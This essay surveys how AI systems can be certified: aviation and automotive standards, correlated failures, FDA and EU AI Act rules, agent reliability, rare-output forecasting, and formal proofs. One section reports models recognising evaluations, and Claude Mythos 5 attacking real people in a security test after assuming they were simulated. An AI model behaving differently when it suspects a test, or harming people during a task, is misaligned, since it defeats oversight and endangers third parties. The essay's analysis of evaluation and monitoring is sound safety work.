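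Shadow operations could provide much better evidence. If 100 airliners each fly 3,000 hours in a year, they log 300,000 hours, enough to show a failure rate below 10⁻⁵ per hour if the system makes no errors. The software must stay the same all year, and someone must be able to tell from the recordings when it was wrong.

### The draft industry standard and its limit at level C

Regulators usually accept an industry standard as one way to meet their rules. For machine learning, that standard is meant to be a document that a joint committee of SAE International and EUROCAE is writing, called ARP6983 in the United States and ED-324 in Europe. Its process is also W-shaped. The first edition covers only supervised learning, in which a model learns from labelled examples. The model must be trained offline and stay frozen once deployed. The standard applies to crewed and uncrewed aircraft and to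 air traffic systems, but not to components above level C or the equivalent level for ground systems.

The standard was still unpublished at the start of December 2026. The committee had aimed for June 2026, after an earlier ballot produced about 1,800 comments. *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering* (2026) found it listed as a draft on 2 October, and the working group's page, EUROCAE's *Artificial Intelligence*, still lists it as one, with a target date of 31 December 2026. A report on reinforcement learning and a set of worked examples are due in June 2027. Developers who want approval before then have to agree the requirements with the authority case by case.

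The drafters say the limit is meant to guard against "novelty uncertainties". Bezzecchi and colleagues add that the committee has not agreed on any guidance for levels A and B. EASA also does not yet accept learned components at these levels, citing limited experience and the lack of accepted methods.

The limit also happens to be close to what developers can show by testing. A hundred machines running day and night could demonstrate the level C figure in four months, but they would need 34 years for level B and 3,400 years for level A. A certifier of a level C component can therefore ask for direct statistical evidence of its failure rate, although the draft relies mainly on the development process. For levels A and B, a developer would need another kind of argument, such as a proof that covers every possible input, which is feasible only for small networks with few inputs.

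### Redundancy and shared errors

Another way to reach low failure rates is to combine parts that fail separately. Suppose a network that detects pedestrians misses 1 in 1,000, and a separate monitor misses 1 in 100. If their failures are independent, both miss the same pedestrian in 1/1,000 × 1/100 of cases, or 1 in 100,000. Without independence, the correct calculation is

P(both miss) = P(detector misses) × P(monitor misses, given that the detector missed)

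The last factor is 1 in 100 only if the monitor fails independently of the detector. If the monitor misses everyone the detector misses, the pair still misses 1 in 1,000, the same as the detector alone.

Failures can be related even when neither part influences the other, because some situations are hard for both. Suppose 2% of pedestrians wear dark clothes at night, and the detector misses 4% of them and the monitor misses 40%. For everyone else, the rates are 0.02% and 0.2%. The overall rates are still about 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100. But pedestrians in dark clothes whom both parts miss now make up 0.02 × 0.04 × 0.4, or 0.032%, of all pedestrians. That is about 1 in 3,100, or 32 times the 1 in 100,000 we would expect if the failures were independent overall, even though they are independent within each group.

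In general, the joint rate is the product of the two average rates plus the covariance of the two miss rates across situations. The covariance is positive when both parts tend to miss more often in the same situations. It can be zero or negative if the situations in which they miss differ enough, for example if the monitor uses radar, which works as well at night as by day.

In Knight and Leveson's 1986 experiment, students at two universities worked separately to write 27 programs from one specification for deciding whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. Over a million test inputs, the programs failed on average about 0.07% of the time, and six never failed. If their failures had been independent, two or more programs would have failed together on about 130 inputs. This happened on 1,255 inputs, including two on which eight programs failed. The students had often made mistakes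 at the same difficult points in the problem.

The experiment used students and a single problem, so the factor of ten may not apply elsewhere. It is still strong evidence against assuming that programs fail independently just because different people wrote them.

Networks trained on the same data can share far more of their errors. The error and disagreement rates of McCoy's language models imply that two of them were both wrong on at least 12% of the standard test on average, compared with 2.5% if their errors were independent. When one model was wrong, the other was also wrong more than three-quarters of the time. If the pedestrian monitor shared the detector's misses to this extent, the pair would miss about 1 in 1,300 pedestrians.

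Using models from different developers may not be enough to make their errors independent either. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Elliot Kim and colleagues compared hundreds of language models. On one public leaderboard, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. The larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when their developers and designs differed.

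To check the claimed rate of 1 in 100,000 directly, a tester needs about 300,000 independent pedestrians, none of them missed by both the detector and the monitor. Testing the monitor only on the detector's misses requires about as many pedestrians. The monitor must catch about 300 of these misses without a failure to show that it fails on at most 1% of them, and the detector misses about 300 pedestrians in 300,000. Staging hard cases is quicker and can reveal a shared weakness, but it cannot establish the rate unless the tester knows how often each kind of case occurs.

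For conventional systems, aviation rules give credit for independence. Two suitably independent parts at level B can together perform a function whose failure would be catastrophic. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, EASA does not allow a lower level for a learned component just because it is part of a larger system. This rules out some sensible designs, such as a network backed up by a simple, fully checked controller, but it prevents developers from claiming independence for two networks that learned from the same images.

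### Safety cases for road vehicles

Car makers in the United States certify their own vehicles, so no authority has to approve the software before sale. The industry's standards instead help a company build a safety case, a structured argument, with evidence for each claim, that a system is safe enough for a stated use.

The older standard, ISO 26262, deals with faults such as a broken sensor or a programming error. ISO 21448 covers systems that cause harm while working as designed, for example when a camera network classifies a white lorry as sky. It sorts scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether the developer knows about them. The developer tries to make the known hazards acceptably rare and to find the unknown ones by testing and by monitoring cars on the road. Waymo's trouble with freeway closures shows how hard both tasks are. Closures were a known hazard by April 2026, but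 its cars were still driving into closed lanes in November.

ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, applies both standards to AI. Developers derive safety requirements for the learned component from the hazards of the whole car, then use these to set requirements for the data (*The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features*, 2026). If the analysis shows that cyclists at dusk are a hazard, the dataset needs a stated number of examples, and the tests must cover them separately. The standard also calls for monitoring after release.

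UL 4600, a standard for self-driving vehicles, lists the topics a safety case must address and requires an independent assessment, but it doesn't prescribe a technology or a pass mark. SAE International's *Verification and Validation of AI/ML-Based Systems in Ground Vehicles* (2026) adds general, optional methods for testing AI components.

This approach is more flexible than aviation's because a company can use whatever evidence suits its system, including crash rates over millions of miles of driving. But the company also chooses what to claim and how to argue for it, and a long, well-organised argument can still depend on one bad assumption, such as that two networks fail independently.

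### Changing a medical device after approval

Medical software often has to change after release, because hospitals buy new scanners and patients differ from place to place. A significant change normally needs a new submission to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Since December 2022, the law has let the agency approve certain changes in advance as part of a predetermined change control plan. The FDA's guidance for AI, which it finalised in December 2024, asks for three parts:

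1. A description of the planned changes, for example retraining a program that finds bleeding in brain scans so that it works with a new type of scanner.
2. A protocol for making and testing them. It covers the new data, the retraining, the tests with their pass marks, and how users will get the update.
3. An assessment of the benefits and risks of each change and of all of them together, and of how the tests control those risks.

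If the retrained model passes, the company can release it without another submission. If it fails, or if the change goes beyond the plan, the company must keep the old version or apply again. The device's intended use must stay the same.

Under a plan of this kind, regulators approve models that do not exist yet, so the plan's value depends on the test each model has to pass. Each update therefore needs new test cases, or a test set that someone other than the developer keeps secret. Each patient group also needs its own pass mark, because retraining can raise average performance while making results worse for one group.

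### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act covers many industries. Its strictest technical requirements are for "high-risk" systems, which include AI used in hiring and credit scoring and AI that serves as a safety component in certain regulated products. Article 15 requires these systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to perform consistently throughout their life. Providers must state the accuracy and how they measured it in the instructions for use. They must make the system as resilient as possible to errors and faults, and the Act suggests backups for this. They must also protect it against attacks such as poisoned training data and adversarial examples. If the system keeps learning in use, they must limit the risk that biased outputs affect its later inputs. Article 10 requires data that are relevant, sufficiently representative, and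 as complete and free of errors as possible.

The Act does not define "appropriate" with a number. A provider could meet the duty to declare accuracy by reporting an error rate of 5%, but whether that is appropriate would depend on the use and on technical standards.

None of these duties applies to high-risk systems yet. They were due to take effect in August 2026 for the uses listed in the Act and in August 2027 for AI in regulated products. An amendment moved these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, respectively. It entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026).

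The requirements apply to aircraft and cars only indirectly. For aviation, Article 108 of the Act changes the EU's basic aviation law so that future rules take the high-risk requirements into account, and NPA 2025-07 is EASA's response (EASA (2026)). Aircraft makers will therefore have to meet EASA's version of the requirements, on EASA's timetable.

### Evidence about the process and about the product

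The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has objected to the draft standard ARP6983/ED-324 because it places more emphasis on how developers build a model than on evaluating the model they deploy. The FAA wants requirements based on measurable characteristics. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, these are the model's precision, its behaviour inside and outside the design domain, its expected error, the statistical confidence in its output, its sensitivity to small changes in the input, and how completely the data cover the valid inputs.

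Supporters of process evidence can point out that conventional software has always depended on it, since nobody can test for a billion hours. A good process also finds faults that tests miss. Suppose the people labelling images for the aircraft detector mark distant gliders as birds in both the training set and the test set. The model could then learn to ignore gliders and still get a perfect score. An audit of the labelling would reveal the mistake, which more testing with the same labels would miss. The committee also argues in its presentation that a system is most likely to do what its designers intended if machine learning rules demand more rigour where failure would do more harm.

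Critics can reply that nobody has measured how much a good process lowers the failure rate. This problem is worse for machine learning, because an audit of the process would have reached the same verdict on all 100 of McCoy's language models, although some handled sentences with subject and object swapped far better than others. With conventional software, reviewers can at least read the programs that two teams wrote under DO-178C and see how they differ.

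The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, has a different objection. It told Halldale that "black box" systems are unsuitable for safety-critical functions if nobody can understand or track how they reach decisions. Under that standard, neither a careful process nor a good test result would be enough for a deep network. The standard would exclude most vision networks, including some that might prevent accidents.

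Conservative Bayesian inference can show how much process evidence would reduce the testing needed. Suppose an assessor is 90% confident, from the process alone, that a component fails less than once in 10 million hours. To be 95% confident that it meets the level C figure, the assessor then needs about 75,000 failure-free hours instead of 300,000. But someone has to justify the 90%, and no records show how often components built by the W-shaped process are that reliable. Approvals at levels C and D could start to provide such records if authorities published the failures they found.

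The FAA has used both kinds of evidence. Collins Aerospace asked it to approve a small neural network that recommends cruising altitudes to pilots, replacing a slower calculation. The network performed a level D function, and pilots could ignore its advice. Collins described the network and its design domain, how it had collected the data and trained the network, and how the network performed in tests. The FAA and Collins agreed on how this evidence could satisfy the existing rules, and the network still had to meet the usual requirements for its level.

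The critics have the better argument about substituting a process audit for a test of the model, because one process can produce both acceptable and unacceptable models. But a test result is only as trustworthy as its data, and a certifier can judge the data only by examining how the developer collected, labelled and separated them. For a level C component, the certifier can reasonably demand both an audit of that work and a statistical test of the exact version that will fly.

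## What can be guaranteed for general-purpose language models and agents

A certifier can test an aircraft detector against its stated function and operating conditions, but a general-purpose language model has no stated function or operating conditions to test against. The same model may translate a letter, explain a blood test and write a program within an hour. Many models now also work as agents, which take actions such as running code or sending email, read the results and choose the next action. Developers "cannot yet guarantee that these systems will always behave as intended", according to *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests new models before their release.

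### Any text and any task

GPT-2 has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, so there are about 10⁴⁷⁰ possible 100-token prompts, and the model will answer any of them. A tester can sample prompts that people have already sent, but users ask for new things as models improve, and some search for prompts that make a model misbehave. The i.i.d. assumption therefore holds less well here than for a medical scanner.

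The right answer also depends on the request and often on who is asking. A question about the fatal dose of a drug may come from a nurse or from someone in danger. Nobody has written a specification that covers such cases. The error bounds for language models described earlier can be stated without one because they limit only the loss on the next token or the accuracy on one kind of task.

A claim about an agent has to identify the version by its standing instructions, tools and permissions as well as its weights, because a model with the same weights can do far more damage with access to a bank account than without it.

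### A hundred steps at 99%

Suppose an agent gets each step of a 100-step task right with probability 0.99, the steps are independent, and one mistake ruins the task. It then completes the task with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%.

| Success per step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

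In 2025 the philosopher Toby Ord suggested thinking of this as a half-life. If the risk of failure is the same in every minute of work, an agent that completes half of all ten-hour tasks will complete 99% of tasks only if they last about nine minutes or less. Ord found that this pattern roughly fitted METR's data on software tasks, but warned that it might not hold for other kinds of work.

Real steps are rarely independent. If the agent fails at every step of 1% of tasks and never fails at the others, it gets 99% of steps right and completes 99% of tasks. If it gets exactly one step wrong in every 100-step task, it also gets 99% of steps right but completes no tasks. So without the independence assumption, getting 99% of steps right is compatible with any completion rate from 0% to 99%.

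An agent can also repair its mistakes. One that catches nine in ten of them before they do damage has an effective error rate of 0.1% per step and completes about 90% of its tasks. But steps may get harder as a task goes on, because the agent has to keep track of more and works from its own earlier output, including any mistakes. If the error rate rises steadily from 1% at the first step to 3% at the last, the completion rate drops to 13%.

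Testing whole tasks is safer because the steps within a task need not be independent. If an agent completes 300 tasks without a failure, the rule of three gives 95% confidence that its failure rate is below 1%. The tasks themselves must still be independent and resemble those that users will set.

### Forecasting behaviour too rare to see in a test

A developer who sees no harmful answer to 1,000 test queries can conclude that fewer than 0.3% of such queries produce one. For a service that handles a billion queries a day, that allows up to three million harmful answers. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) learn more from the same 1,000 queries by measuring how close each one comes to producing a harmful answer.

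They call the chance that a given query produces the behaviour its elicitation probability, p. A query that the model nearly always refuses may still have a p of one in 10,000. The method has four steps:

1. Take a sample of queries and estimate p for each.
2. Convert each p into a score, −ln(−ln p), which rises as p rises.
3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line between them and the logarithm of the share of queries that score higher.
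4. Extend the line to the number of queries expected in use.

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, a branch of statistics about the largest values in a sample. For many distributions, the upper tail takes one of three shapes, and for one of these, the Gumbel, the line is nearly straight. If p is the probability that the worst query succeeds on a given attempt, a straight line means that −ln p shrinks by the same factor every time the number of queries grows tenfold. Suppose −ln p is 12 for the worst query in 100 and 9 for the worst in 1,000, a factor of 0.75. The forecast for 100,000 queries is 9 × 0.75², or about 5.1. The worst query in 1,000 therefore succeeds about once in 8,000 attempts, and the worst in 100,000 is forecast to succeed about once in 160.

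Jones and colleagues tested this on requests for instructions to make ten dangerous chemicals and nine biological substances, using 100,000 machine-written queries for each. In most of the tests, p was the probability of one particular harmful sentence, which they could calculate without sampling any answers. When they used 900 queries to forecast the worst of 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time. Across all settings, 72% of forecasts were that close, and the average error was about fiftyfold. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores.

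A more realistic test checked at least 100 sampled answers per query from Claude 3.5 Haiku for useful instructions anywhere in the text. In 75% of cases, the forecasts were right about whether the worst query would succeed more than half the time. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) estimates each query's risk with less computation and applies extreme value theory to the results.

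A small risk per query can add up over many queries. If each of a million queries has a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful answer, the chance of at least one harmful answer is 63%.

These forecasts help in deciding where to look for problems, but they are not guarantees. They assume the line stays straight beyond the data, which Jones and colleagues checked only up to 1,000 times the number of test queries. They also assume that queries in use come from the same distribution as the test queries, but an attacker adapts their queries to the model.

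### Probabilities too low to sample

In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) studied a cleaner problem, the probability that a small transformer ranks a particular token highest when its input is drawn from a formally defined distribution. They chose tokens with probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion and allowed each estimation method 65,536 runs of the model, too few for ordinary sampling to find most of these tokens even once. To determine the true probabilities, they ran each model on about four billion random inputs.

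Importance sampling did best. It draws inputs from a distorted distribution in which the rare token is more common, then corrects for the distortion. Suppose the distortion makes the inputs that produce the token 10,000 times as common, and 10 of 1,000 samples produce it. Each of those 10 counts as 1/10,000 of a case, so the estimate is one in a million.

This works only if the search finds such inputs, and some may be impossible to find. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that computes a cryptographic hash, a code designed so that nobody can work backwards from it to an input. A search would fail here, but we can still estimate the probability of a given code by treating the codes as random. Wu and Hilton therefore also tried to estimate probabilities from the model's internal activity. Their main method splits this activity into two parts, assumes that the parts are independent,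 and combines every first part with every second part, which turns 65,536 real samples into about four billion artificial ones. The method beat ordinary sampling but not importance sampling.

The models had at most four layers, the inputs were strings of independently chosen tokens, and the behaviour was a single token. A harmful plan that an agent carries out over an hour is much harder to define, and its probability is harder still to estimate. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) continues this work by splitting a rare event into a chain of more common ones. If an event requires passing four levels, and one in 100 of the inputs that reach each level pass it, the event's probability is one in 100 million, but each estimate only involves a probability of 1%.

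### Models that suspect a test

Every method so far treats a test as a sample of what will happen in use, an assumption that becomes doubtful when the model can tell the two apart. In a pre-release test, AISI found that Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether a model behaves as its developers intend. The figure is from 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on AISI's work.

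Suppose a model takes no harmful action in 3,000 test runs. The rule of three then gives an upper limit of 0.1% on its rate of harmful actions. But if the model suspected it was being tested in 96% of the runs, and might have behaved differently otherwise, only the other 120 runs show how it behaves when it suspects nothing. For 120 runs, the limit is 2.5%, 25 times as high. The difference between testing and use is a distribution shift that the model can detect, and more tests of the same kind do not remove it.

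The 96% does not show that suspicion made the model behave better, because a model can consider the possibility that it is being tested and dismiss it, or act the same either way. Anthropic's own figures are more relevant. The blog post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that the company examined the model's internal activity during audits and linked awareness of a test to a choice the model made in 43% of transcripts, up from 32–36% for three earlier models. cheema complains that Anthropic says little about whether the choices got better or worse, or by how much. The criticism is fair, since a certifier needs the size and direction of the effect to correct a test result for it.

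Suspecting a test can make a model behave better or worse. In July 2026, during an AISI security test, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the test. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues replayed the situation in simulation (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, 2026) and found that the model often reasoned, without good grounds, that its targets were part of the simulation. It also often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. They recommend treating bad behaviour in a test as important evidence even if the model thought nothing was real. Good behaviour under the same suspicion deserves less weight, because the suspicion may be what made the model behave well.

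Testers can try to make tests harder for a model to recognise. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes a tool that imitates realistic working conditions. Testers can also suppress a model's internal signals of suspicion and see whether its behaviour changes, as Anthropic did with an earlier model in 2025. Monitoring an agent at work avoids relying on artificial tests, but Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, report that many properties that let monitors catch bad behaviour are weakening, some faster than they expected.

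### Guaranteed safe AI

If tests cannot settle how a model will behave, a proof might. David Dalrymple and colleagues set out the most ambitious version of this idea in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024). They call a system "guaranteed safe" if it comes with a quantitative guarantee produced by three components:

- a world model, which is a mathematical description of the system's surroundings and of how its actions affect them
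- a safety specification, which states the property the system must have
- a verifier, which provides a proof or comparable assurance that the system meets the specification within the world model

For an AI that controls an insulin pump, the world model would be a set of equations for how blood sugar responds to insulin, food and exercise. The specification might be that the chance of dangerously low blood sugar is below one in 100,000 on any day. The verifier would have to show that the AI's doses meet this limit for every patient the equations describe.

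The common objection is that nobody has an adequate model of the physical world. Andrew Dickson argued in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that proofs apply to symbols, and that a model of something like the human body would need data that nobody can collect in enough detail. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* answers that the world model does not have to be complete. The detail it needs depends on the specification and the use, and the model can be deliberately pessimistic. For example, the insulin equations could let a patient's sensitivity to insulin vary more widely than doctors have ever seen.

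That is a good answer for an insulin pump but a much weaker one for a chatbot, whose effects depend on what millions of people do after reading its answers. Learning the world model from data does not remove the difficulty. In *Towards Safe World Models* (2026), a survey of 163 works, Yu warns that accurate predictions alone do not make a world model safe to rely on, since errors can also enter through observations, memory, planning or feedback. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes learned models that people can analyse formally, with a measurable error, but presents this as a vision rather than a finished method.

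Critics also point out that people disagree about what counts as harm. The proposal allows several specifications, or a probability distribution over them, and a developer can start with narrow ones such as the limit on low blood sugar. Ammann, in *Safeguarded AI*, a programme plan from May 2026, suggests limiting the probability of a harmful outcome compared with doing nothing. She also wants research on how the people affected could deliberate about acceptable risks. These ideas help when the possible harms are few enough to list, which they are not for an assistant that will take on any task.

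Finally, the proof covers only the model of the world. Dalrymple and colleagues build this into their definition, which promises safety "with respect to the world model". If ε is the proved limit on the risk, then

P(harm) ≤ ε + P(the world departs from the model)

Suppose the proof limits dangerously low blood sugar to one day in 100,000, but on one day in 1,000 the patient does something the equations leave out, such as running a marathon with a fever. The guarantee for real life is then about one day in 990. Even reducing ε to zero would improve it only to one day in 1,000. To show that such days occur less than once in 100,000, the developer would need about 300,000 independent patient-days without one, and so would still need the statistical testing that the proof was supposed to replace.

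Ammann replies that people can concentrate on checking the specification and the assumptions, because a machine checks everything else. The plan also includes monitors that compare observations with the world model while the system runs. If the observations stop matching the model, a monitor could hand control to a backup controller, as in the Simplex arrangement.

### ARIA's change of plan

The British research agency ARIA has funded work on this proposal since 2024, in a programme first directed by Dalrymple. The organisers originally aimed to show that advanced AI could run safety-critical systems under mathematical guarantees. They hoped this would build a consensus that powerful AI should act only through a verified "gatekeeper".

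ARIA has since given up a large part of that plan. In *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that ARIA stopped selecting a team to develop specialised AI for the programme because general models were improving faster than expected and would probably soon have the necessary skills anyway. ARIA moved the £18 million set aside for that work to tools for writing and checking proofs. Ammann, who has taken over as director, adds that timely international agreement on gatekeepers now looks less likely.

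According to the programme's web page, *Safeguarded AI*, ARIA also cancelled a second round of funding for physical applications. The programme has a budget of £59 million, of which £22 million goes to eight projects that test whether AI can help prove that real software and hardware are secure. These projects range from containing AI agents to protecting code on millions of Android devices. Earlier projects, including one on pharmaceutical supply chains, continue to their planned end.

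Ammann still names energy grids and medical devices as later targets. But the programme ends in late 2027 and now focuses on software, where an adequate world model is easiest to write. It will probably produce useful tools without settling whether anyone can model the physical world well enough.

### What cheaper proofs change

Until recently, another objection was that formal proofs take too much work. In 2009 Gerwin Klein and colleagues proved that seL4, the core of an operating system, meets its specification. The proof took some 20 person-years and around 200,000 lines, for a program of about 8,700 lines.

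AI has largely answered this objection. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers. He had found the proof with the company's model Claude, as Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). It was 17 million lines long, about 85 times the length of the seL4 proof, and was written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities, which maintain the language and its library of proved mathematics, certified the proof the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), after several independent checks. Further computer checks, described in Michael Rubinstein's *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), confirmed both this proof and a later version of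 76,000 lines. Nobody had to read 17 million lines or trust Claude, because the checker is a small program that accepts only valid steps.

The hard part of proving an AI system safe is stating what to prove. The Riemann hypothesis, by contrast, has an agreed statement that takes a few lines. A checker would accept a correct proof that a pump is safe for patients who never exercise, even though real patients do. Making proofs easier to produce reduces the work of verification and can reduce ε, but it does not reduce the probability that the world differs from the model, and it does not define harm. AI can help people draft world models and specifications and look for gaps in them, but the checker will not catch the mistakes that remain.

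A better prover also cannot prove that a trained network behaves correctly on every input in the stated set if the network misbehaves on one of them. Even when a network does have the required property, the shortest proof may be far too long to write down. Most complexity theorists believe that NP differs from coNP, which would make this unavoidable for some networks of the ReLU type discussed earlier. Making proofs easier to produce will therefore help most with systems designed to be provable.

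### Proving the code instead of the model

Programs are such systems. A developer can leave the language model unverified and ask for proofs about the code it writes:

1. A person writes a specification of the program.
2. The model writes the program and a proof that it meets the specification.
3. A checker examines the proof, and the program runs only if the proof is valid.

The guarantee does not depend on the model's weights, its training or whether it detects that it is being tested. The proof for the braking monitor described earlier likewise holds for any network. Dalrymple notes that a proof is much harder to game than a set of tests. A program can pass 100 tests by storing the 100 expected answers, but a proof has to cover every input.

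The specification remains a weak point. Suppose someone specifies only that a sorting program must output a list in ascending order. A program that always returns an empty list meets this specification, so they also have to require that the output contains exactly the same items as the input. These two conditions are enough for a sorting program, but a web shop or a hospital records system needs hundreds, and some of its requirements, such as being easy to use, have no formal definition.

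The proof also holds only if its assumptions about the compiler and the hardware are true, and a buyer needs a reason to believe that the installed program is the one the proof covers. Even so, the approach has worked in practice. Ammann cites an American defence programme in which verified components, including seL4, withstood sustained attacks by professional testers on real systems, one of them a helicopter.

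Verified code can also limit what an agent does. Suppose an agent can make payments only through a small program that refuses any payment that would take the day's total above £100. If someone proves that the program does this, and the agent has no other access to the money, it cannot spend more than £100 a day, whatever text it reads and however many steps it takes. It may still spend the £100 on something useless. Guarantees of this kind are the most practical ones available for agents today, and they become easier to produce as AI gets better at writing proofs.

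### Compact proofs about small transformers

Researchers have also tried to prove properties of the architectures used in language models. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Jason Gross, Rajashree Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) does this for very small transformers trained to output the largest number in a list.

With four numbers from 0 to 63, there are 64⁴, or about 16.8 million, possible lists. Running the network on every list is one way to prove its accuracy, but with ten numbers there are about 10¹⁸ lists, which is too many to run. A shorter proof has to use knowledge of how the network works. These networks pay most attention to the largest number and then copy it to the output, so the proof can check how much more attention the network pays to larger numbers than to smaller ones, and how reliably it copies each number. One such proof needs a number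 of checks that grows with the cube of the number of possible values, and 64³ is about 262,000.

Gross and colleagues tried 102 proof strategies on networks trained with 151 different seeds. Shorter proofs required more understanding of the network and usually gave looser bounds. The bounds were tighter when the account of how the network works was more accurate. Researchers could therefore use such bounds to test whether they have understood a network.

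The main obstacle is what they call compounding structureless errors. An explanation describes the weights only approximately and leaves many small remainders with no visible pattern. If there are 100 remainders of size 0.01 with random signs, they typically add up to about 0.1. A proof has to allow for the case in which they all have the same sign, which gives 1. The problem gets worse as errors pass from one layer to the next, and large language models have many layers and billions of weights. Assuming that the remainders are independent would give a figure close to 0.1, but only as an estimate. Wu and Hilton's method for internal activity makes an assumption of this kind, so it also produces estimates rather than proofs.
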